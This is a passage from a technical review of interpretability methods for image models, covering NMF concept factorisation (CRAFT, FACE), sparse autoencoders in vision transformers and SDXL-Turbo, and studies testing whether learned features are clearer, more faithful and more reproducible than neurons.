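For the class "chain saw", the factors in a ResNet-50 seemed to represent the engine, the blade, people's heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Fel and colleagues also examined a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that the network had classified as a shovel. The two most influential factors seemed to represent dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow. An ordinary heatmap would have shown which parts of the photograph influenced the classification, but not what the network had recognised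 in them.

#### Importance, location and subdivision

To measure how much a factor matters, Fel and colleagues multiplied the strength of every factor by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and recorded the output Y. The importance of factor i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y with only factor i varying)] ÷ Var(Y),

where Var is the variance and E averages over the settings of the other factors. This does not assume that the output is linear, and it includes the effects a factor has only in combination with others. But it does not show whether the factor raises or lowers the output. If the output is linear and the factors contribute +2 and −1, as in the worked example, their indices are 4/5 and 1/5.

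Each row of A is an average over a crop, so the factorisation does not show where in an image a factor appears. Fel and colleagues recovered the location by calculating how each pixel affects the factor's strength. The strengths come from a search with many steps, and differentiating through every step would be awkward, so they differentiated the equations that the final solution satisfies.

Some factors remained hard to understand, possibly because the later layers of a classifier merge everything that belongs to the same class. For these, Fel and colleagues took the 10% of crops in which the factor was strongest and factorised their activations in an earlier layer. They split factors for parachutes in this way. (A later section discusses their tests of whether people find the factors meaningful.)

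#### Keeping the prediction, or starting from names

CRAFT still fits its factors to the activations and measures their importance afterwards. *FACE* (2025) adds a second term to the error that penalises factors if replacing the original activations with the factorised ones changes the network's predictions. This addresses the problem of neurons that are important but only slightly active.

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by starting from names. A language model proposes 25 phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To estimate how well each phrase fits each patch, they draw a small red circle on the patch and have CLIP compare the marked image with the phrase. These scores become the table Z, so the method learns only D. For a new image, it keeps D fixed and calculates the strengths from the network's own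 activations.

They compared the methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 classes. The insertion score measures how well the most important factors restore the prediction when one adds them back, and the deletion score measures how much the prediction suffers when one removes them. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Named factors | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
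| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE, an earlier method based on NMF | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Plain NMF on the same patches | 0.942 | 0.507 |

Plain NMF kept the network's accuracy unchanged, but removing its top factors did the least damage. So factors can describe a layer well without isolating what the network depends on.

The scores do not measure whether the names are right. Removing a factor called "pointy ears" could damage the prediction even if the factor covered the whole head. In photographs of skin lesions, Akash and colleagues found that many named factors followed the lesion's border instead of its interior, which matters more for diagnosis. The deletion score for these photographs was only 0.418.

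### Patches in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the activations for a patch are a less reliable guide to what is at that place in the image, because the network mixes information between patches from the start. It also often makes its prediction from a separate summary list that doesn't correspond to any patch. The activations in the residual stream can be negative, so standard NMF does not apply directly.

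Akash and colleagues also ran their method on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The factors reproduced 98% of the predictions, but the deletion score was only 0.02. They explain that this score can't be compared with the others, because the summary list kept its original information when they removed factors from the patches. The maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" was strongest on the rock and water around a crocodile. The maps for colours were better, such as the one for "yellow peel" on a banana.

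A patch's activations also encode its position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses averages over the dataset and over positions to split each patch's activations into a position part and a content part, which add up to the original. Unlike NMF, this split has only one solution. It can keep a factor from merely meaning "left side of the picture", but it does not separate a dog from the grass, since both are content.

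Most newer decompositions of transformers use sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries are much larger. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied them to six of the 24 layers in CLIP's image network. The features followed the familiar progression from colours and textures to objects, with whole scenes towards the end. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, learned 32,000 features for DINOv2 from 1.4 million images, with about eight active per patch. Together these accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations. (One can also apply NMF to features like these instead of neurons, as the next section describes for an image generator.)

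Some of the features that mattered most for classification were active everywhere except on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. In a photograph of a rabbit, one such feature was active on the patches around the rabbit, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the rabbit. Hiding parts of the image in this way shows that the feature depends on the rabbit, while a map of where it is active would suggest that the network relies on the background.

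They also described each patch of an image as a weighted average of about ten reference points, each of which was itself an average of patches from the same image. This reproduced the activations about as well as the sparse autoencoder did. The comparison favours the reference points, which they fitted to that one image, while the autoencoder's features have to work for every image. Still, the result supports the idea behind neuron groups, that a single photograph contains few enough things to describe with a short list.

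Fel, Wang and colleagues suspect that a patch is a sum of several such averages, for example one for the kind of animal, one for position and one for depth. They proved that, if so, the activations of a single layer generally do not determine the separate parts. This is a more general form of the problem of the dog that appears only on grass, and more images of the same kind would not necessarily solve it. They suggest looking at earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate, and at how the network combined them.

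## Sparse features and their groups in an image generator

A few factors can summarise one photograph, but the next photograph needs a new set. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one large dictionary of features from millions of patches and uses it for every image. Once a researcher has worked out what feature 500 represents, they can look for it in any image. But a single image may have hundreds of active features, so it also helps to group them.

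### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the list of activations at one patch. The autoencoder processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a table of weights, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score.
2. A sparsity rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Any negative scores also become zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds h by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score.

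In symbols,

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c))

h′ = W_dec s + b,

where s lists the strengths of the features, and b and c are learned constants. Column j of W_dec is the direction of feature j, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − h′‖², over many patches.

The encoder contains the weights that detect a feature, and the decoder contains the pattern that the feature adds to the activations. The same distinction applies to the three-neuron code for cats, cars and trees.

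The loss doesn't refer to concepts, but researchers hope that a few features can rebuild a patch well only if each captures something that recurs in many images, and that people will recognise it. A feature that is never in the top k gets no training signal from this loss, so researchers usually add a second term that trains these "dead" features to produce their own reconstruction.

With the rule above, a patch of plain sky gets as many features as a patch with a face in it. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n patches, their rule keeps the n × k highest scores, wherever they occur. Suppose k is 2 and there are two patches:

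| Patch | Scores | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Sky | 2, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 2, 0.2 | 2 |

After training, a fixed threshold replaces the rule, so the features of one patch don't depend on which other patches are in the batch. The threshold is the average, over several batches, of the lowest score the rule kept. In a language model, Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. They measured how well the features rebuilt the activations but did not test whether people found the features clearer. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used the same rule for the image generator Stable Diffusion and found more active features in the centre of pictures than near the borders.

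The directions in the dictionary can include negative weights, so the method works for activations of either sign. The strengths are never negative, so one can then apply NMF to them.

### Features in SDXL-Turbo

SDXL-Turbo is a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a picture in one to four steps. Eleven of its blocks of layers bring in information from the prompt. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, switched off each of these blocks in turn and chose the four that affected the picture most. For 1.5 million prompts, they recorded what each block adds to the network's activations at every cell of a 16 by 16 grid. Each addition is a list of 1,280 numbers, and their autoencoders describe it with a dictionary of 5,120 features. (The 1,280 numbers are not neurons. The neurons are in layers inside the block, which has 51,200 of them.)

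With ten active features per patch, the reconstruction captured 74% of the variation in the block called down.2.1, but only 59% in mid.0. To measure how clear the features were, Surkov and colleagues took ten pictures from the top 5% for each feature and used CLIP to calculate how similar they were. They did the same for neurons:

| Block | Apparent role | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons |
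|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features did better than the neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0.

Surkov and colleagues tested how often the features in down.2.1 miss their concept. They had GPT-4o label each feature, found the 100 prompts closest to each label and generated pictures from them. On average, a feature was active in at least one part of the picture in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of pictures from random prompts. Some of the misses may come from wrong labels or from pictures that didn't follow the prompt, but features, like neurons, can evidently miss cases of their concept.

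#### Adding and removing features

To test whether the features affect the picture, Surkov and colleagues changed a block's addition u at selected patches to

u′ = u + A · f,

where f is the feature's direction and A is a strength that they chose, negative to weaken the feature. They could have edited the feature's strength and run the decoder instead, but then the picture would also have lost everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. One feature in up.0.1 adds a tiger's markings wherever the user applies it, for instance to the face of a pirate.

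The effects were more local in some blocks than in others. Surkov and colleagues strengthened and weakened features in pictures where they were already active. In up.0.1, pixels in the active region changed roughly three to five times as much as pixels elsewhere, but in down.2.1 the ratio was only about 1.3. (This follows their description of the results. The caption of their table has the two regions the other way round.)

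They also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to compare features with neurons. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a leopard on a rock and a bird in the same place. They generated both pictures from the same noise and found the features that differed most between the leopard and the bird. They then generated the bird again, adding features from the leopard and subtracting features from the bird. A good edit brings the picture closer to the leopard prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing the picture more than necessary.

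The edits used 40 to 640 features, 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, or "steering", which transfers the whole difference in activations without dividing it into units. Features worked better than neurons for changing content, colour, material and style. Neurons worked better for replacing objects, if the picture was allowed to change a lot. The other four categories showed no clear difference. Every method failed at one of these, changing a pose, probably because the edits add the same numbers at every selected patch, while making a dog jump requires different changes in different places.

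The main advantage of the features was that far fewer were needed. Forty features are 0.2% of the 20,480 in the four dictionaries, whereas the smallest set of neurons was 6% of the total. However, the comparison didn't include sets of 40 neurons, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage is real. The edit also used 40 features rather than a single feature for "leopard". Steering worked about as well as the features, and any method that transfers enough of the difference will make the bird more like a leopard, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the features are the right way to divide up the activations.

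When Surkov and colleagues removed a cat's headphones from a picture, the headphones reappeared elsewhere in it, a failure they describe as frequent. They had changed only the patches where the headphones had been, and the prompt still included headphones.

### Grouping features into factors

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes a drawing program, Paint With Ember, that combines both kinds of decomposition. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Cammarata was one of the program's developers. The program works on down.2.1, the composition block:

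1. SDXL-Turbo generates a picture, and the program records the block's activations at 256 patches.
2. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 10,240 features and k = 10 turns them into a table with one row for each patch and one column for each feature. On average, about ten numbers in each row are above zero.
3. NMF splits this table into two smaller ones, as in the previous section, except that each factor is now a weighted group of features instead of neurons.
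4. A language model that can read images proposes a name for each factor.

For a picture of a horse in a field, three factors were named "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually gave the most intuitive elements to paint with.

A user can then edit either of the two small tables. Suppose there are only four patches in a row, and the horse factor consists of 3 units of a "mane" feature and 2 units of a "legs" feature:

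| Edit | Strength of "horse" at the four patches | Weights of "mane" and "legs" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Paint a horse on patch 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Move the horse two patches to the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Erase it from patch 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Double its strength everywhere | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Reweight its features | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Multiplying the tables gives the new strengths of all the features, and the dictionary turns these into activations from which the network continues. Painting a horse on patch 4 adds 3 units of "mane" and 2 of "legs" there. Doubling the horse factor's strength everywhere has the same effect as doubling both of its weights, so getting a different kind of horse requires changing the proportion of "mane" to "legs". Goodfire changed a factor's proportions in this way to make a boat less like a sailboat and more like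 a ship with large sails.

These edits are much better evidence of what a factor causes than a map of where it is active. In the public version, the prompt sets only the style, and the program can generate a picture without one. The painted factors must therefore supply the content, so the activations of this one block are enough to determine roughly what appears where.

The edits are weaker evidence that SDXL-Turbo uses each factor as a unit. NMF can often divide the same picture in several ways, as with the dog that appears only on grass, and more than one division might work well for painting. The edits also show that a factor can be sufficient to produce an object, but not that it is necessary. A horse might still appear without the horse factor if the prompt or another block supplies it. Goodfire's evidence consists of selected examples. The company did not report how often the edits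 succeed, or compare the factors with groups of features chosen in another way.

### The cat head

Autoencoder features, like neurons, may not correspond one-to-one with concepts. Goodfire found no single feature for a whole cat head, but it did find features for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around the face, among others. NMF grouped such features into a factor. Painting with this factor produced a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest feature did not.

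The same dictionary has features for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire had not expected such specific features this early in the network, and suggests that some concepts are distinctive or common enough to get their own features. This could also help explain the cat head. Buzz Lightyear looks much the same in every picture, so one direction can reconstruct him well. Cats differ in colour, fur and angle. An autoencoder limited to about ten features per patch can describe more cats by combining features for a few parts than by using one feature for the average head.

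The cat head is a single example, and Goodfire judged it by eye. The factor may have added more activation in total than its strongest feature did alone, and a fair comparison would give both the same overall strength. A dictionary of a different size might have contained a cat-head feature (the next section covers how features split as dictionaries grow). The example shows that a feature need not match a whole concept, but not how often this happens. Goodfire reports that many factors are dominated by one feature, and for those the grouping adds little.

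### Features for positions and actions

Some features are hard to picture because they don't represent an object. Goodfire found one that was active only in the four corners of images, and another that was active only along the top border. SDXL-Turbo is not given the position of each patch, but its activations somehow come to contain it. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from the activations entering each of the four blocks, and the classifiers were right 96 to 99% of the time.

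Goodfire's automatic labels fail for these features. To illustrate a feature, Goodfire generated pictures from an empty prompt while steering towards that feature, a technique that *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page of Surkov and colleagues, introduced as a kind of preview. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a label based on three such pictures. But a picture generated for "the top border" has to contain something, and that content is misleading. A map of where the feature is active over many images would make the feature's meaning immediately clear.

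Position features also interfere with the grouping. NMF often used whole factors for them, and these factors appeared as stripes along the borders. Goodfire therefore left position features out when fitting the factors.

Other features represent actions, such as opening one's mouth, hugging or squaring up to fight. When a user paints the fighting feature between two animals, the animals turn to face each other and bare their teeth. A feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress adapts to whoever is in the picture, so a monkey raises its paws and a Minecraft figure raises its block-shaped arms.

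The monkey did not grow human hands, so this feature does not simply add them. Its effect depends on the activations around it, as with the door neurons of the church generator. The feature may represent the gesture in a general form, or it may represent something close to human hands, which the later layers replace with whatever fits the animal. The painted examples are not enough to tell which. In either case, a picture of the feature in isolation would leave out much of what it does.

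### Measuring edits in other diffusion models

Most diffusion models use many more steps than SDXL-Turbo, and the effect of a feature can depend on the step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could predict where objects would appear from the features at the first step, with an average IoU of about 0.26, when the model's own estimate of the picture was still unrecognisable.

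Tinaz and colleagues then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them everywhere else. This worked early in generation but not later. In the middle stage, one attempt to move a book turned a teacup into a book. Changing the style did work in the middle stage, where adding a "cartoon" feature produced the cartoon look and left the arrangement alone. Adding one early on rearranged the picture without making it a cartoon, and adding one in the final stage changed only small details of texture. They had to use a different feature at each stage, matched by label, so some of the contrast could come from the features rather than the timing. Early edits also had to be strong, probably because connections that skip the edited block carry the original information past it.

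In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) avoid the matching problem by training one autoencoder on the activations from six steps together. They first subtract what a linear formula can predict from the previous step, so that the features describe what is new. In one test, they switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. The five features that changed most identified the step of the switch 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This shows when a feature has its effect, but Yeung and colleagues point out that the meaning and causal role of the features remain open.

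#### One feature or several

The cat-head problem arises again when researchers try to make a generator forget a concept. Cywiński and Deja score each feature by taking its share of all feature activity in pictures with the concept and subtracting its share in pictures without it. Most features score close to zero. They select every feature that scores above a threshold and multiply its strength by a negative number, so they usually change more than one feature. In a test with 50 styles and 20 objects, they report better results than earlier methods.

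SAEmnesia, a later method, assigns one feature to each labelled concept. This can be too restrictive when a concept is spread over several features, according to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which instead trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of features. *CASL* (2026) also adds concept labels, to match features to concepts people can name. All three methods use information about concepts that the ordinary reconstruction loss lacks.

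Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured most directly what one feature can do. In *D-Scope*, they trained 150 autoencoders on two image generators and tested 1,000 edits, such as changing a dress to a red one. For each edit, a program chose the feature whose most active patches best matched the text, then added that feature's direction to the object. For comparison, they used the full difference in activations between pictures generated with and without the change.

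A single feature, chosen by the better of two methods, achieved on average 79% of the full difference's effect in one generator and 69% in the other. That is more than the cat head example would suggest. But the edits changed properties such as colour, material and texture, for which one feature is more likely to be enough than for a whole object. Xu and colleagues also tried several strengths for every edit and kept the one with the largest effect, so a user who had to pick a strength in advance would probably get a smaller effect.

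An autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well without providing a useful dictionary. One captured 99.97% of the variation in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features, which left few to choose from. Features with a strong effect on the object could also change the rest of the picture. In the first generator, single features changed the surroundings slightly more than the full difference did, despite having less effect on the object. In the second, they changed the surroundings slightly less. Xu and colleagues suggest that the side effects occurred because they chose each feature by what activates it, which depends on the encoder, while its side effects depend on the direction that the decoder adds to the network.

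## Whether learned features are clearer and more faithful than neurons

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because they expected the features to be easier for people to recognise and closer to what the network uses. As with neurons, later layers may not use a feature that matches a concept, and a network may depend on a direction in which nobody can see a pattern. Researchers therefore have to test the two expectations separately, by asking people whether they recognise a pattern and by intervening in the network to check whether it uses the feature.

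### How well people recognise a neuron's pattern

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the recognition test that Zimmermann and colleagues later used, in which people choose which of two photographs activates a neuron more. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure how useful synthesised images are, and included real photographs only as a baseline. In their main experiment, ten people judged neurons in InceptionV1. They were right 92% of the time when given photographs as examples, 82% when given synthesised images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when given no examples. In a second experiment, people who had worked with such networks did no better than people who had not.

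Zimmermann and colleagues found that neurons were no clearer in larger or more accurate vision networks. But they acknowledged that their task assumes features line up with single neurons. If a newer network spreads its concepts over more neurons, its neurons could look as unclear as before even though some other description of the network had become clearer.

### Neurons compared with factors

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* by giving people the same task for neurons and for learned factors. The factors came from the form of matrix factorisation used in CRAFT, whose first author, Thomas Fel, was also part of this team. The researchers recruited 481 people online and collected 16,835 responses. That is exactly 35 per recruit, so the total apparently includes responses from the 89 people they left out of the analysis.

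They studied 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, and paired each neuron with a factor:

1. Find the 300 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Factorise the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these photographs into ten factors.
3. Keep the factor that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Show a participant nine photographs that strongly activate the neuron, or the factor, and nine contrasting ones. Ask which of two further photographs belongs with the first nine.

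Each participant saw either neurons or factors, never both.

In the first experiment, Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes choose correctly without recognising the pattern. In one trial, the weakly activating photographs showed monkeys. A participant could rule out the monkey among the two choices and still have no idea what the neuron responded to. For the second experiment, they therefore took the contrasting photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes if there were too few. They managed this for all but one of the neurons. The third experiment repeated the controlled task with VGG16:

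| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with factors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, related classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Factors did better than neurons in all three. If we assume that participants either recognised the pattern and answered correctly, or guessed, the accuracy of 76.2% for neurons means that they recognised the pattern in 52% of trials, and the 85.1% for factors means 70%. For VGG16, the shares are 54% for neurons and 63% for factors. Factors are clearer, but people recognised a pattern for many of the neurons too.

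The advantage in ResNet50 almost doubled when Colin and colleagues removed the shortcut, so the shortcut had not caused it. But after looking through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

They also report that the advantage grows in deeper layers. Accuracy with factors rose with depth, with a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But with about 80 pairs in each network, a difference as small as 0.24 versus 0.38 could easily arise by chance. The evidence that factors become clearer with depth is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gap between factors and neurons widens.

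### What the pairing can show

The experiment seems to show that a clearer pattern lies behind a neuron's strongest responses. Because each factor comes from its neuron's own top photographs, the experiment is less informative about whether a dictionary of learned features would be a better basis for the whole layer.

One reason is that the factor was selected from ten, whereas the neuron did not go through a similar selection. Colin and colleagues explain that a randomly chosen factor might contain only noise, and that choosing the most important one would have been unfair to neurons. Their rule is reasonable for finding the main pattern in the 300 photographs, but a fairer comparison would have used the neuron that was most active on those photographs, relative to its usual range. Some of the factor's advantage may therefore come from selecting a prominent pattern rather than from combining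 neurons. Participants also never saw the other nine factors, which a researcher using the full dictionary would have to interpret.

The choice of photographs may also have helped the factors. Colin and colleagues ranked the photographs for each factor within a pool of only 2,900 of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set: the 2,500 that activated the paired neuron most and the 400 that activated it least. Suppose a factor responds to dogs and also to a kind of boat that leaves the neuron inactive. Most of the boats would be missing from the pool, so the factor would appear to respond only to dogs. The photographs that activate the neuron most, however, are always in the pool.

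Colin and colleagues took their strongly activating examples from the top 150 photographs. In harder tests, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understand a neuron's weaker activity poorly, and that the neurons that are clearest at their strongest activity do not reliably stay clear at weaker levels. Colin and colleagues did not test weaker activity for factors, so people may understand it just as poorly.

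### How far the factors are from single neurons

If a factor put nearly all its weight on one neuron, replacing the neuron with the factor would change little. Colin and colleagues measured this with an axis-alignment score. For a factor d in a layer of p neurons,

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ ÷ ‖d‖₂) ÷ (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A factor that consists of one neuron scores 1, and a factor with equal weight on every neuron scores 0.

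The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a factor with equal weights on m neurons has ‖d‖₁ ÷ ‖d‖₂ = √m, so a score of 0.40 corresponds to about 195 neurons and 0.45 to about 166. Real factors have unequal weights, and a few neurons may dominate, but these factors are clearly not single neurons.

Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. The score can't establish this, because a code can be distributed without superposition, like the three-neuron code for cats, cars and trees. A factor also includes all the neurons that tend to be active together in the chosen photographs, even those the network doesn't need to recognise the pattern.

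How networks rank on clarity can depend on whether one compares their neurons or their factors. ResNet50 and VGG16 had about equally clear neurons, but ResNet50 had clearer factors, 85.1% against 81.5%. The finding that scale does not improve clarity may therefore be true of neurons but not of networks as a whole. Two networks are too few to tell, and they differ in much more than size.

### Whether the network uses the factors

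Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each neuron and factor contributed to the network's answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. In ResNet50 they found no significant difference between factors and their paired neurons, and in VGG16 the factors contributed slightly more. By this measure, the clearer patterns did contribute to the network's answer. However, the measure is approximate, and they did not remove the factors to see what the network would do without them.

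Sparse autoencoders raise more serious doubts because they learn thousands of features, and a dictionary that large may contain clear features for reasons unrelated to the network's computation. The main tests come from language models, and researchers have not yet shown how far the results apply to a small set of factors in an image classifier.

#### Features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared them with sparse autoencoders trained on versions of those models whose weights had been randomised. In some versions they randomised all the weights, and in one they kept the trained lists of numbers that represent the input words. As a control, they fed a trained model new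 random numbers each time a word occurred, so a repeated word had a different representation each time.

A language model described each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks, while the control scored near chance. The scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks in the smallest model. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for both kinds of network.

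This is less mysterious than it sounds. Text already consists of distinct words, and a random network does not erase the differences between them. If an input is a sum of patterns x = Dz, where z lists which patterns are present, then multiplying it by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The patterns now have different directions, but the same list z still shows which are present. A sparse autoencoder can find these directions, and a language model can describe them accurately. In one random network, a feature responded to the word "papers". The language model correctly named the word in its description and added that it often refers to written documents. That added knowledge came from the language model, since the random network had learned nothing.

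Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe. This is good evidence against the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing beyond the input. The average description score is still flawed, because a feature for the word "papers" can score as high as one for an abstract idea.

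#### Random features in a trained network

A causal test seems to offer a stronger reply, because changing a feature that merely accompanies a concept should not change the model's answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used a trained language model but froze either the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder directions at their random starting values. In a milder version, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

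For the causal test, they took the activations for a word such as "Paris" and replaced the strengths of some features with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The table gives this score for one type of autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B, and the share of variation in the activations that another type reconstructed:

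| Autoencoder | Variation reconstructed | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 60% | 0.63 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the intended fact and succeeds completely on the others. Measured from 0.5, the fixed random directions raise the score only about a third to a half as much as the trained features do. This suggests that the paper's conclusion, that causal editing cannot distinguish learned features from random ones, needs qualifying.

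The milder version matches the trained features, but its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so each feature has a lot of room to learn.

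Still, it is worrying that fixed random directions have any success at this test. The procedure learns which features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can combine poor ones into a partly successful edit. A causal test is more convincing if the researcher names the feature in advance and changes only that one. The results for finding concepts are less favourable to trained features. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from the single best feature, trained features and fixed random directions both scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity.

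Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variation but found only three of the 3,200 features. An autoencoder using the stricter TopK rule found almost all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as is realistic, TopK found 43% of the features and the other three types of autoencoder found 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

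### Different features from the same data

A neuron is part of the network, so everyone who examines the same trained network finds the same neurons. An autoencoder, however, learns its features starting from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

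Since the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they first paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

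Training more autoencoders reduced the problem slowly. With nine, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones had excellent descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary represented something quite different. A researcher who trains one autoencoder will probably miss features that are easy to understand.

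#### Features that return and features that do not

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries, different models and a stricter matching rule that included the encoder.

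GPT-2's predictions depended more on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, passed the result back to GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next word. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than made up for the unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

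Even the unstable features may reflect something real. If activations vary equally in every direction of a plane, one autoencoder might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The closest directions are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature would count as reappearing even though both autoencoders found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Unstable features from different runs lay largely in the same region of the activation space, and this region had fewer effective dimensions than the region of the stable features. When they built artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane and 80 that were not, the 80 reappeared in nearly every run and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

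In such a region, the set of directions may be a better unit than any single feature. If so, much of the objection holds for anyone who wants one feature with one name.

Other remedies make the features themselves more reproducible. In an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of limiting their number, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it reconstructed 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for the TopK type with about the same number of active features. The archetypal autoencoder in the comparison with DUNE ties its features to typical examples of the data. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the data about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. This method avoids most of the trade-off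 between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several autoencoders.

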